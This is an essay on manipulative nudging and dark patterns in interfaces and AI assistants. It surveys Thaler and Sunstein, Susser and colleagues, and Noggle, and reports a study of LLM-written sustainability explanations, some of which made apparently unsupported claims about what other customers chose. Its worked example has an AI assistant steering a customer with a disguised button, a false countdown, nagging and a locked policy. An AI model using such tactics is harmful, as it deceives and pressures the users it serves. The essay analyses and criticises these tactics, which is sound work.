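# Manipulative nudging in AI-driven interfaces: how visual and urgency cues shift choices, and when they become coercive

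## Nudges, dark patterns and the ways an interface can steer a choice

Websites, apps and AI assistants that offer options have to lay them out somehow, and the layout affects what people pick. A designer can enlarge a button, brighten its colour, put a countdown beside it or show it again after the user has refused. Much of this is harmless and some of it is useful. Nudging becomes manipulative when it steers people by bypassing or misusing their judgement, but philosophers, designers and lawyers disagree about which designs do that. The disagreement now matters to legislators because on 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, whose Article 10 would ban deceptive or manipulative interfaces (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026).

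### Choice architecture and nudges

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented to the person choosing. The standard example, from *Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008), is an imaginary director of school food services named Carolyn, who rearranges cafeteria food without changing the menus. Some of her schools put desserts first and others put them last, while some have French fries at eye level and others have carrot sticks. In the story, consumption of many items rises or falls by as much as 25 percent. Thaler and Sunstein call Carolyn a choice architect, a term that also covers anyone who designs a ballot or an enrolment form and a doctor who describes two treatments to a patient. None of them can avoid the role. Carolyn has to put the food somewhere, and even a random order would leave children at some schools with a worse diet than children at others.

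The same is true of a screen, where something has to be most prominent. Busch and Fletcher (2024), in *Harmful Online Choice Architecture*, conclude that no user interface can be perfectly neutral, though some serve people's own preferences better than others. They also point out that online designers can experiment on an unusual scale. Carolyn needed hundreds of schools and a team of volunteers to run her test, while an online firm can try alternative designs on its own users and record how each one affects their choices.

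A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably shifts behaviour without removing options or significantly changing their costs. Thaler and Sunstein add that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid, so placing fruit at eye level counts but banning junk food does not. In one of their examples, Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam etched the image of a housefly into its urinals, and spillage fell by 80 percent in the airport's own trials. The fly works through visual salience, the degree to which a thing stands out from its surroundings and attracts attention, without offering a reason or a reward.

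The definition of a nudge leaves room to argue about how much effort it can add. Putting sweets in an obscure corner makes them slightly harder for shoppers to get, and Thaler and Sunstein accept such added effort only while it stays low. Thaler later coined the word "sludge" for friction added on purpose to keep people from acting in their own interest, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a long search to cancel. *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism* (2016) argues that people debating whether nudges are acceptable have paid very little attention to their disagreements about what a nudge is.

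### Fast and slow thinking

Most explanations of why nudges work distinguish two kinds of thinking. One is fast, automatic and effortless, and makes a person duck when a ball comes flying. The other is slow, deliberate and effortful, and a person needs it to multiply 411 by 37. Thaler and Sunstein call them the Automatic System and the Reflective System; psychologists often write System 1 and System 2. A well-known puzzle shows how the two can produce different answers. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, most people say ten cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the right answer is five cents. The mistake is easy to find, but many people miss it because they don't check their first answer.

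In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) treat a preselected default as an automatic nudge and a social-influence cue, which appeals to what other people favour, as a reflective one.

This two-system model is a simplification. The "systems" are labels for features that often go together, and an ordinary decision about money draws on both. Fast thinking can also be accurate. Accomplished chess players can judge a position well at a glance because long practice has trained their quick reactions, and rules of thumb save effort and often serve people well. A cue is therefore not objectionable merely because it works quickly. Bold or red warnings work quickly too, and few people would want them to be harder to notice.

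### What a decision-support interface controls

A decision-support interface is a screen or assistant that presents, ranks or recommends options while the user makes the final choice. Examples include comparison sites and chatbots that ask about a customer's needs and then propose a product. The definition excludes software agents that complete the purchase themselves, like those Halimeh and colleagues tested. With decision support, the user still makes the last click, so the design of the screen around it matters a good deal.

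The interface controls which options appear, and a customer will rarely buy a plan that the assistant leaves out. It also controls their order, and people tend to favour options that rank higher. Finally, it sets the default, which is the outcome if the person changes nothing. Defaults work partly through inertia, but Busch and Fletcher report that they are strongest when people read them as an endorsement by someone who has thought carefully about the options. An assistant that presents itself as an expert adviser could plausibly benefit from that reading, whether or not it has earned it.

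Highlighting mainly involves colour, size, contrast, position and motion. These cues can draw the eye towards an option or hide it, as when a designer sets key information in a colour close to the background. Timing covers when a question arrives, how long the person has to answer and how often it comes back. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, cite a pattern that the French data protection authority named "last minute consent", in which the service asks for personal data when the user is hurrying to finish something else. Urgency cues, such as countdowns and low-stock warnings, are also a matter of timing because they signal that the chance to choose will soon end.

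Wording is the last of these controls, and it can shift a choice even when every word is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon describing an operation. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree if told the operation has a 90 percent survival rate than if told it has a 10 percent fatality rate, though the risk is the same.

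The UK's Competition and Markets Authority catalogued 21 practices of this kind in its *Evidence review of Online Choice Architecture and consumer and competition harm*. The companion paper, *Online Choice Architecture* (2022), groups them by whether they affect the structure of the choice, the information people use or the pressure they feel.

It helps to distinguish an AI assistant's recommendation from how it is displayed. An algorithm may select a plan for good or bad reasons, and the layout then affects how much weight users give that selection. Busch and Fletcher note that people are more likely to follow a recommendation at the top of a vertical list than one in a horizontal row, where the options look more equal. The design can therefore be heavy-handed or plain whether the recommendation is sound or self-serving.

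### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion influences a person by offering reasons or information to weigh. An insurance broker who explains that one policy covers floods and the other does not is persuading, even if the broker hopes for a sale. Coercion, at the far end, is pressure that leaves a person no acceptable alternative. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines it as the use of force or threats to control what someone does, and uses the robber's "Your money or your life" as the model case.

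Manipulation lies somewhere between persuasion and coercion. In ordinary speech it covers guilt trips, exaggeration and nagging that wears a person down. Not everything people call manipulative fits on a single scale from gentle to forceful, because a guilt trip applies pressure while a well-told lie may apply none. Broadly, manipulation is influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgement, though philosophers disagree about how to define it precisely.

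According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no consensus about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Theorists also disagree about what counts as coercion. Many hold that only threats can coerce, but Kiener notes that others include certain offers, and even nudges that impose heavy psychological burdens. In *Manipulation in politics*, Noggle (2021) calls it "both important and difficult" to distinguish manipulation from related forms of influence. This is even harder on a screen, because one page can combine a true reason for choosing an option, a distracting colour and a barrier to choosing anything else.

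### Dark patterns

In 2010 the user experience specialist Harry Brignull coined "dark patterns" for tricks in websites and apps that get people to do things they did not mean to do, such as buying or signing up for something. His examples include the "roach motel", which is easy to enter and hard to leave, and "confirmshaming", which words the option to decline so that users feel guilty about clicking it. Mathur, Acar and colleagues crawled about 11,000 shopping websites for *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019) and identified some 1,800 instances of dark patterns.

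The term "dark pattern" is now usually used broadly, for an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make, often against their interests. Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns*, write that some of these designs deceive users while others covertly manipulate or coerce them. The term alone therefore does not specify whether a design deceives, manipulates or coerces.

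Researchers do not agree on how to define dark patterns. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar compared 19 definitions from academic papers, regulators and legislation, and found no element common to all. Eight leave out the designer's role, and ten do not cover who benefits or who is harmed. Some definitions do not fit their own examples. One influential paper defined dark patterns as deceptive and then included nagging, which is annoying but not deceptive.

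Researchers disagree most sharply over whether a dark pattern has to be intentional. Baroni, Puska and Pereira (2026), in *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon*, treat intent as essential because it separates designs that exploit people from an inexperienced designer's mistakes. *Dark Haptics* (2025), a study of manipulative vibration and touch feedback on phones, quotes a definition that covers any design that impairs autonomous and informed choice "regardless of the designer's intent". The second definition is easier to apply to a layout selected through a long series of automated tests, because it may be hard to find anyone who meant to mislead.

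Writers disagree about what to call dark patterns. Brignull now uses "deceptive patterns", partly to avoid the associations of "dark". Busch and Fletcher find that label too narrow because nagging and obstruction need not deceive anyone. They prefer "harmful online choice architecture", the phrase in their title.

### One insurance choice on four screens

Suppose a customer asks an AI assistant to help choose between two home insurance plans, Plan 1 and Plan 2. The assistant favours Plan 1, and it could present the choice in four ways.

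- **Screen A** marks Plan 1 "recommended" and gives reasons, all of them true. Plan 1 covers water damage, which the customer had asked about, and it has a lower excess, the part of any claim that the customer has to pay.
- **Screen B** gives no reasons. Plan 1 has a large button in a bright colour. The button for Plan 2 is grey and looks inactive, but it still works, and one click on it buys Plan 2.
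- **Screen C** keeps the design of screen B and makes the button for Plan 1 flash. Beside it a clock counts down from ten minutes, with a notice that the offer will then end. The notice is false: when the clock reaches zero, the same plan remains on sale at the same price.
- **Screen D** brings the offer of Plan 1 back each time the customer declines it. It also blocks the way to the customer's existing policy, including the documents and the claims form, until the customer accepts.

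Catalogues of dark patterns name most of these parts. The contrast between the two buttons on screen B resembles "interface interference", in which a design favours some actions and makes others harder to notice. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar list the false clock as a "countdown timer". The returning offer is "nagging", and the locked policy is "forced action", which requires users to do one thing before they can get to another.

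The description does not include whether Plan 1 is actually better for this customer or which plan earns the insurer more. These facts are necessary for judging the screens on some accounts of manipulation but hardly matter on others.

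## The view that a nudge is legitimate while the options stay open

Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised the word "nudge", give the best-known defence of nudging. They argue that a designer may steer people as long as those people can easily choose otherwise, the steering leaves them better off by their own standards, and the designer would be willing to defend it in public. They call this position libertarian paternalism. It is libertarian because nobody loses an option, and paternalist because the designer is trying to improve other people's choices.

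### What the designer has to show

The argument starts from a cafeteria, where the food has to be arranged in some order. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, doubt that anyone would want the director to choose that order at random, or to make customers as obese as possible, when she could choose the one she thinks best for them. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, also consider a seemingly neutral policy of giving customers what they would have chosen on their own. But many customers have no firm preference before they reach the counter. If they take more of whatever comes first, the director can't infer their real wishes from what they take, because her layout influenced their choices.

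Employers face the same problem with retirement savings. Thaler and Sunstein cite a study in which initial enrolment in a company plan rose from 49 to 86 percent when the company enrolled employees automatically and let them opt out, instead of waiting for them to join. Requiring everyone to answer yes or no does not avoid this problem, because it also raises enrolment, though by less, and imposes a choice on people who would rather not make one.

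If some influence is unavoidable, designers need a way to tell which influence is acceptable. In *The Power of Nudges, for Good and Bad* (2015), Thaler proposed three rules. Nudges should be transparent and never misleading. Opting out should be as easy as possible, preferably with a single mouse click. And there should be good reason to believe that the behaviour being encouraged will improve the welfare of the people being nudged.

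An easy way to opt out preserves freedom and also limits the damage from a bad nudge, because people can ignore it. Sunstein and Thaler accept that planners make mistakes and come under pressure from private interests, and they describe the right to opt out as a safeguard against both.

Thaler and Sunstein worded the welfare condition in two ways. In 2003 they wanted to measure "better off" as objectively as possible, and counted a choice as inferior if the person would change it given complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower. In a later editorial, *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), Thaler wrote that the goal he and Sunstein had stressed was to help people make better choices "as judged by themselves". The second wording gives designers less freedom. An insurer that believes everybody needs flood cover can't justify a nudge by that belief alone if its customers,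 on reflection, would rather keep the money.

The publicity condition comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein say it forbids a government to select a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. One reason they give is that a government that hides an indefensible policy risks serious embarrassment when the facts come out. They give more weight to respect for the people it governs. For a company, the equivalent test might be whether its managers would be content to let customers read the design memo.

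### A dose warning and a green badge

The view is most convincing in a case like a hospital prescribing screen. Suppose a doctor types in ten times the usual dose of a drug and the dose field turns red. The field had to have some colour, and leaving it white would have made the error easier to miss. The doctor can still order the dose, which may be right for an unusual patient. The cue serves an aim doctors already have, which is to avoid harming patients, and the hospital could describe it in a training manual without making it less effective. The red works quickly and may cause some alarm, but the four conditions allow that. According to The New York Review of Books, Sunstein thinks tobacco warnings should be graphic enough to cause strong visceral reactions.

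Now suppose the hospital changes the trigger, so that the field turns red whenever a doctor picks a drug from a supplier that pays the hospital no rebate. The colour and the number of clicks stay the same, but the warning no longer serves the doctor's aims, and the hospital would be unlikely to announce the practice. Because the two warnings look identical, judging a visual cue on this view requires knowing its purpose and accuracy as well as its appearance.

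A green badge on a hotel with a genuine environmental certificate also does well on most of the conditions. The booking page has to put the certificate somewhere, guests can easily pick another hotel, and the site can defend a true badge in public. The badge meets the welfare condition less well, because much of the benefit goes to people other than the guest.

Sunstein and Thaler use a separate term, "libertarian benevolence", for nudges that help third parties, and their main example is organ donation. They reported that over 90 percent of people made their organs available in countries that presumed consent, against under 20 percent in the United States, where donors had to sign up. *Nudges and Nudging* (Sunstein, 2025) also includes nudges against air pollution, as a remedy for market failure. The badge therefore helps guests who care about the environment do something they already want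 to do. If a guest does not care, the defence must rest on the good the badge does to others, rather than on making the guest better off "as judged by themselves".

### AI-written explanations for greener choices

Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) tested this kind of steering in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, using explanations that an AI model wrote for each user. They recruited 529 people online and asked about half to choose an instant coffee and the rest to choose a hotel in Vienna. Each person first picked and ranked the features they wanted, such as a dark roast or a pool. A recommender then showed four options that matched the person's most important wishes equally well. Only two had a verified environmental attribute, either greener packaging or a certificate. The researchers left out real brand names, prices and ratings so these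 could not sway the choice.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a two-sentence explanation for every option. One group read only about how the options fitted their preferences. For the other three groups, the explanations of the two greener options also mentioned the environmental attribute, and both options carried a sustainability badge. The plain version only named the attribute. The framed version described a benefit, for instance that recyclable packaging helps reduce landfill waste. The social version mentioned that other customers had chosen the product for its packaging or certificate.

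Without any environmental information, 51 percent of people chose one of the greener options, about what chance would produce. With the plain version, 54 percent did, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. The framed version raised the share to 69 percent and the social version to 67 percent, with no significant difference between coffee and hotels. The framed and social versions also made the decision feel easier.

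The framed version meets the four conditions fairly well. All four options stayed on the screen and were equally easy to choose, and the environmental claims came from the product's record. A second AI model rated 99.2 percent of those claims as supported, and two researchers who checked a sample almost always agreed with its ratings. Some of the wording still overstated the facts, such as an explanation that credited a certified hotel with "helping preserve the planet for generations to come".

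The social version is harder to defend. The prompt asked the model for an observation about what similar customers "actually did", but the paper describes no purchase data behind the resulting sentences, and the fact check covered only the environmental attribute. A shop that made up such sentences would break Thaler's rule against misleading nudges, even if the coffee were environmentally friendly.

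The choices were also hypothetical, and Halimeh and colleagues note that nudges often have much larger effects in academic studies than in large field deployments. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the badge either. The plain version had the same badge and hardly changed anyone's choice, but in a pilot study the text had markedly weaker effects without the badge, so a strong effect may require both the wording and the visual cue.

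### Why open options may not be enough

The inevitability argument is weaker than it looks. An insurer has to give its two buttons some colour, but it could give them the same colour. The need for some layout is no reason to choose the one that sells most. The argument is even weaker for motion and time pressure, because an ordinary page has no flashing button or countdown. An essay in Cato Unbound accuses Thaler and Sunstein of exploiting a framing effect themselves, because people tend to accept the description of a situation they are given, and the "new paternalists" regularly describe paternalism as inevitable.

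Thaler and Sunstein did not rest their whole case on inevitability. In their 2003 paper, they also defend moving desserts to a separate location, so that diners have to get up for one. This move is avoidable, but they support it because some diners would welcome help in resisting temptation. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1*, replies that objecting to particular nudges is reasonable but objecting to nudging in general is pointless. When judging a screen, accepting that reply gives critics most of what they want, since each cue then needs its own defence.

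Whether a nudge is "easy to refuse" is hard to measure. A researcher can count the clicks it takes to reach the other option, but people who don't notice that a cue is steering them won't think to resist it. The savings plan's low exit rate is hard to interpret for this reason. Thaler and Sunstein take it as a sign that most employees are satisfied, but they also say that inertia might be the major reason defaults stick, which would keep the exit rate low too.

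The sustainability experiment has a similar gap. People in all three environmental groups noticed the topic to about the same degree, but only two of the groups changed their choices, and the questionnaire did not cover whether people thought the wording had swayed them. Thaler's demand for transparency is meant to deal with this. It works well for a dose warning, which has to be noticed to have any effect, but less well for a slightly brighter button, because users can see the colour without knowing its purpose. A company could also be willing to defend its colour scheme in public even if its customers never learn that the colours are meant to influence them.

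The hardest problem concerns the words "as judged by themselves". If a layout helps form people's preferences, it may also produce their later approval. Sunstein and Thaler recognized this problem in 2003. They wrote that a planner might copy what the majority would choose, but that this method is circular if the majority's choice depends on the default. They suggest either making people choose explicitly or adopting the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of. On a screen, however, an explicit choice still needs a layout, and people may fail to opt out because of inertia.

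Asking people afterwards is no more reliable. In the experiment by Halimeh and colleagues, all four groups reported average satisfaction with their choice of between 5.78 and 5.93 on a seven-point scale, although the wording had changed what many people picked. By that measure, people would have endorsed being nudged and not being nudged about equally.

Some preferences hold firm whatever the layout. In one of Sunstein and Thaler's examples, an ice cream shop makes asparagus the default flavour, and customers are unlikely to take it because they already know what they like. A doctor's wish not to overdose a patient is at least as firm. The welfare condition is clear in cases like these, but much less so for unfamiliar and complicated products such as insurance, where a cue can more easily shape what people want.

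Thaler responds to the abuses by classing them as sludge instead of nudges. He told Quartz in *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels* that sludge has two defining characteristics: "Friction and bad intentions." His 2018 editorial describes it more broadly as "essentially nudging for evil". The narrower definition does not cover a false countdown, which hurries people without adding friction.

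Sunstein once answered critics by describing nudges as "generally transparent rather than covert or forms of manipulation". In *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2* (2025), he now accepts that well-motivated nudges are open to ethical objections if they manipulate, certainly if people have not consented to them. In *Ethical Nudging* (2026), he adds that some nudges might count as manipulation, and gives dark patterns as the example. By manipulation he means influence that does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. He still holds that many nudges promote autonomy. But if a nudge can have a good purpose, leave every option open and still be manipulative, a designer must show more than the first two to establish that it is legitimate.

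On this view, screen A is legitimate. Screen B leaves Plan 2 one click away, so it might pass if Plan 1 really suits the customer, but the insurer would have trouble defending a working button that looks inactive. The false clock on screen C breaks the rule against misleading people, and screen D makes refusing so hard that it is no longer a nudge.

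## The view that a cue manipulates when it gets round a person's judgement

A screen can leave every option one click away and still interfere with how a customer chooses between them. Several philosophers and legal scholars argue that this interference is what makes manipulation wrong. They focus on what happens between seeing a cue and clicking, and treat the outcome of the choice as a separate matter. They disagree about whether the interference consists of hiding the influence, leading the person's thoughts or feelings astray, or leaving too little room for reflection.

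### What goes wrong in the person's thinking

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making, and contrasts it with two open kinds of influence. If the manager of a car dealership wants her sales team to work late, she can argue that shoppers stay out longer in summer, or offer overtime pay, and let the team decide. She can also coerce them by threatening to sack people, but they still understand why they are giving in. A manipulator interferes with how people decide, so that they act without knowing what influenced them.

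Susser and colleagues base much of their argument on two stories about a martini lover. In the first, the martini lover ought not to drink, but friends parade fine martinis past until the martini lover gives in. In the second, different friends know that the martini lover worries about gaining weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where the martini lover will see them, and the martini lover stays sober. Susser and colleagues hold that only the second group manipulated anyone, although it produced the better decision. The martini lover could see what the first group was doing and weigh it like anything else. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), the same three authors argue that a good outcome does not remove the wrong, because they think the deeper harm is to autonomy.

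Nobody knows all the causes of their own choices, so this account needs a limit on what counts as hidden. Sunstein had asked whether a government that requires graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues reply that people rely on assumptions that are usually right. A smoker who sees a frightening picture can guess roughly why it is there and how it works. But if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to introduce the warnings, hoping that smokers would drink instead, that guess would be wrong, and the influence would be hidden even though the cue was in full view.

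Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the idea of leading someone astray. He describes a manipulator as adjusting three "psychological levers": belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, for example, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move these levers away from what the manipulator considers their ideal settings. An advertiser does this by leading a viewer to think a car will bring him youth, vigour and sex appeal, and need not do so secretly.

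The words "as the manipulator sees them" make manipulation depend on what the influencer believes. Suppose two insurers show customers the same alarming photograph of a flooded kitchen. One believes that flooding is the greatest danger to every home, and the other thinks the danger is trivial. On Noggle's account, only the second insurer manipulates its customers. The philosopher Anne Barnhill keeps most of this account but replaces the influencer's opinion with an objective standard tied to the interests of the person being influenced.

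In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), Sunstein judges whether an influence is manipulative by whether it sufficiently engages people's capacity for reflection, and he treats manipulation as a matter of degree. In one example, officials warn people that they will triple their risk of dying from heart disease if they do not take some precaution. Sunstein considers this mildly manipulative even though it is true, because the risk only rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. He is less concerned about telling people what they will lose by wasting energy instead of what they would gain by saving it, because they can still assess the overall effect. The difference may be that people who hear the heart disease warning are not told the baseline risk, which they need to assess it.

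In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein offers another wording, calling manipulation a form of trickery that fails to respect people as capable of reflective and deliberative choice. He demonstrates it by telling his interviewer that he will be terribly sad if people dislike his book, *Manipulation*, and that he has two children and two dogs. In the book, he doubts that any single definition will cover every case.

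### A button that flashes in plain sight

Suppose the button for Plan 1 flashes, and nothing else on the page is misleading. The customer notices the flashing at once and can guess that the insurer wants them to click it, so by the test of reliable assumptions, nothing is hidden.

Susser and colleagues reached a similar verdict on Uber. When drivers tried to log off, the app displayed messages such as one telling them they were $10 away from making $330. The messages played on people's attachment to goals, even meaningless ones, but Susser and colleagues judged them not to be manipulative because they were neither hidden nor significantly targeted. They would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages to when drivers' bills were due.

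This verdict rests on a general argument that manipulation cannot happen in the open. On this view, an influence that people are aware of is coercion if they cannot resist it, and if they can resist it but don't, they have simply acted on bad reasons. That fits the martini lover, who struggles with temptation and loses, better than it fits a flashing button, because movement can draw the eye before the customer has considered anything. The customer may know that the button is flashing without realising how little time they spent on Plan 2. The flash gave them no reason, good or bad, for choosing Plan 1.

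Noggle's account deals with this more easily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his ideals extend to attention, which falls short when a person gives too much of it to something less relevant to the choice. An insurer that thinks the plans equally good but makes one of them flash is trying to cause this. Sunstein's verdict depends on the rest of the page. A flash might leave plenty of room for reflection beside a clear comparison of the two plans, but it might not on a page with only two buttons. He denies that being open about an influence is enough to make it acceptable. He writes that people could still fairly object if a cinema chain announced that its previews contained subliminal advertisements.

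Ordinary usage also counts against the hiddenness test. Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, yet people commonly call them manipulative. Noggle, who wrote that article, defends a rival theory, but the examples don't depend on it. Sunstein's remark about his children and dogs is an open guilt trip too. Susser and colleagues accept the consequence of their definition and deny that blatant guilt trips manipulate anyone, which keeps the definition consistent but departs from how most people use the word.

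### A hidden cue that points to the right fact

Now suppose the customer has asked about water damage. The assistant moves the line about water damage to the top of each plan's description and sets it in slightly heavier type. The customer reads it first, chooses Plan 1 and never notices the heavier type.

Susser and colleagues give two different answers. They write that hiddenness is, strictly speaking, the only necessary condition of manipulation, and that exploiting weaknesses is merely the usual means. By that standard, the heavier type is manipulative, as the calorie articles were. But when they discuss nudges, they call one manipulative if it is hidden and exploits vulnerabilities, and they add that most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend correct weaknesses instead. By this second standard, the heavier type is not manipulative. People also expect a page to put important things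 first, and here that expectation is correct.

The second answer is more plausible, since the first would count every skilled typographer as a manipulator. But if the second is right, whether a cue manipulates doesn't depend only on how hidden it is. Of two cues that are equally hard to notice, one can be manipulative and the other not, because of what they point to.

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well while someone nudges them. Many of the rules of thumb that nudges rely on are good ones, and people can drop them when they see a better way to decide. "Read the top line first" is plausibly such a rule. Parmer also warns that a designer can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designer's ends. An insurer that knows customers trust the top line could fill it with whichever true fact favours Plan 1. Each customer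 would then reason sensibly towards the result the insurer wanted.

### Designers who did not mean to steer

A designer makes the Plan 1 button orange because the company's logo is orange, and leaves the Plan 2 button in the template's pale grey. Customers then overlook Plan 2, though nobody intended this. This is not manipulation on any of the three accounts. Susser and colleagues require that someone intended the influence to be hidden, and Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt. Sunstein reserves the word for intentional acts, though he notes that snow and cold weather also change what people do without much deliberation.

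Suppose that a month later the designer sees the sales figures, works out the cause and leaves the page alone. It is now much harder to call the effect an accident. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulation can consist of wanting a person to do something and being reckless about how one gets them to do it. Michael Klenk, another philosopher, thinks that influencing people is manipulative if one disregards whether the method reveals reasons to them. On Klenk's view, the designer may have been manipulating customers from the first day, if the aim was to sell Plan 1 and the designer never considered whether the colours helped anyone understand the choice. In a survey of the field, Jongepier and Klenk treat it as an open question whether manipulation has to be intentional.

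Susser and colleagues call a strategy a manipulative practice if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation. They introduced the idea because showing that manipulation succeeded requires evidence of its effect on particular people, which is often unavailable. Their account still requires intent, but the idea may be more useful to someone reviewing a page because it is easier to establish what a designer should have expected than what the designer wanted. For the same reason, it is useful for layouts that software selects by automated testing.

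### Whether the test condemns too much

Many ordinary influences get round reflection. Car advertisements show glamorous couples, shops play music, and web designers enlarge headings so that readers don't have to search. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of dressing up for an interview, which it would be odd to call manipulation, even though one good outfit is poor evidence of what a candidate is like from day to day. If getting round reflection were enough to make an influence manipulative, all of these would qualify, as would almost every web page, and the term wouldn't help anyone choose between layouts.

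Sunstein put "sufficiently" into his definition to avoid this, but he concedes that manipulation as he defines it is still pervasive. Susser and colleagues object that how much reflection is sufficient is a question about values. They also think the word causes a contradiction, because Sunstein allows that police may justifiably manipulate a kidnapper. If the trick was justified, they argue, it engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as it needed to, and so was not manipulation. Sunstein had already answered this in a footnote to his 2015 draft, where he says that "sufficiently" refers to the amount of reflection and that whether an influence is justified is a separate question. Their first objection is harder to answer, because Sunstein supplies no measure of sufficient reflection and lists a website redesign that attracts customers to the most expensive products as a borderline case.

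Context settles some of these cases. People know that a car advertisement exists to sell cars, and Sunstein argues that they judge it accordingly. Users of an assistant that offers to find them the right policy think they are getting advice, so they have less reason to discount a bright colour. The objection is therefore weaker for decision-support interfaces than for advertising, but it still applies, because an honest designer can know that users expect advice and still not know what to emphasise.

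### Attention in proportion to what matters

Noggle (2018) argues in *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* that making a fact stand out is manipulative if its salience is out of proportion to its true relevance and importance for the decision, but not if it merely highlights something true and important. By this test, many designs that work without reflection are not manipulative. The red dose warning catches a doctor's eye automatically, but an overdose, unlike a missing supplier rebate, deserves that attention.

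The difficulty is that importance varies from person to person. Water damage aside, suppose Plan 1 costs £60 a year more than Plan 2 but has an excess £250 lower. The lower excess pays for itself only if the customer claims more often than about once every four years. If the page shows the £250 saving in large green type and the premiums in small grey type, the emphasis may be about right for the owner of an old house with bad pipes. But for someone who has not claimed in twenty years, the premiums should stand out more than the saving, so no single layout is in proportion for both customers.

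The influencer, an outsider or the customer has to decide what matters. Under Noggle's 1996 account, it would be the influencer, so an insurer with sincere but terrible judgement would not count as manipulative. An objective standard like Barnhill's would count that insurer as manipulative, but then an outsider has to decide what customers ought to care about, perhaps against their wishes. Letting the customer decide fits Sunstein's complaint that manipulators keep people from assessing costs and benefits on their own terms. It also fits his argument, taken from John Stuart Mill, that people usually know their own circumstances and tastes better than outsiders do.

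A designer can ask users about their priorities, as Halimeh and colleagues did before showing anyone a coffee or a hotel. An insurer could ask how often customers claim and whether they could cope with a large bill, then order the facts to suit. But customers can't rank an exclusion they have never heard of, and the questionnaire is itself choice architecture. Four questions about the excess and none about price would probably lead customers to rank the excess above price. There is also no way to calculate how much larger the type should be for a fact that matters twice as much. A designer therefore can't work out the ideal layout without deciding at least a few things on the customer's behalf.

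It is much easier to spot a layout that is out of proportion. When a cue favours one option over another, a reviewer can check whether it would change if the facts or the customer's priorities changed. If the button for Plan 1 would be large and bright for every customer, whatever they had said and whichever plan suited them, its brightness does not depend on what matters to them. The philosopher Moti Gorin makes the related suggestion that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The reviewer's check requires no opinion about what customers should value, but it does not settle milder cases, such as a page that responds to the customer's answers but gives the excess a little more prominence than it deserves.

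### Verdicts on the four screens

Screen A, which recommends Plan 1 and gives true reasons, is not manipulative on any of the three accounts if the plan was chosen to fit the customer's needs, as it appears to have been. The accounts give different results if the insurer picked Plan 1 for its profit margin and then looked for true reasons to recommend it. For Susser and colleagues, the influence would be hidden in the same way as the alcohol lobby's, because customers would assume that the assistant had chosen the plan to fit their needs. Noggle would have less to object to if the reasons were relevant and the insurer believed they were good.

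On screen B, the grey button that looks inactive is manipulative on all three accounts if the insurer meant it to mislead. It exploits the usually reliable assumption that such buttons don't work, makes people falsely believe that this one doesn't, and keeps them from considering Plan 2 fairly. If the grey button looked usable, the only remaining question would be whether the other button's size and colour were manipulative. Susser and colleagues would probably say they were not, because they are not hidden. Noggle would say they were if the insurer did not think Plan 1 deserved the extra attention. Sunstein would consider them borderline.

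The false clock on screen C counts as manipulation on every account. Customers can see that the insurer is hurrying them, but they are wrong about the facts. For the same reason, Susser and colleagues class it as manipulation when a manager threatens her staff with a convincing fake gun. The accounts differ on the flashing button, as they did without the clock.

The accounts disagree most about screen D, where nothing is secret. For Susser and colleagues, the returning offer and the locked policy are either coercion or pressure the customer could have resisted, and neither is manipulation. Sunstein would probably disagree, since in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters interview he says it is a form of manipulation to make a subscription easy to start and exhausting to cancel. Noggle's most recent theory, published in 2025, treats pressure as manipulative when it works by getting people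 to act against their own better judgement. A customer who accepts Plan 1 out of weariness, while still thinking it a bad idea, might fit that description. A customer who accepts it because the kitchen is flooding and the claims form is behind the lock has made no mistake, so on that theory the insurer has not manipulated them.

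## The view that interests and power decide whether steering is acceptable

An insurer that runs an AI assistant earns money when a customer buys. It can also record what the customer types and clicks, and change the screen at any time, while the customer can do little except choose from the options shown. Several legal scholars think these facts about money and control matter more than whether a particular button bypasses anyone's judgement. They consider steering unacceptable when a company uses its control of the screen to benefit itself at the expense of the people it steers.

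### Purpose and beneficiary

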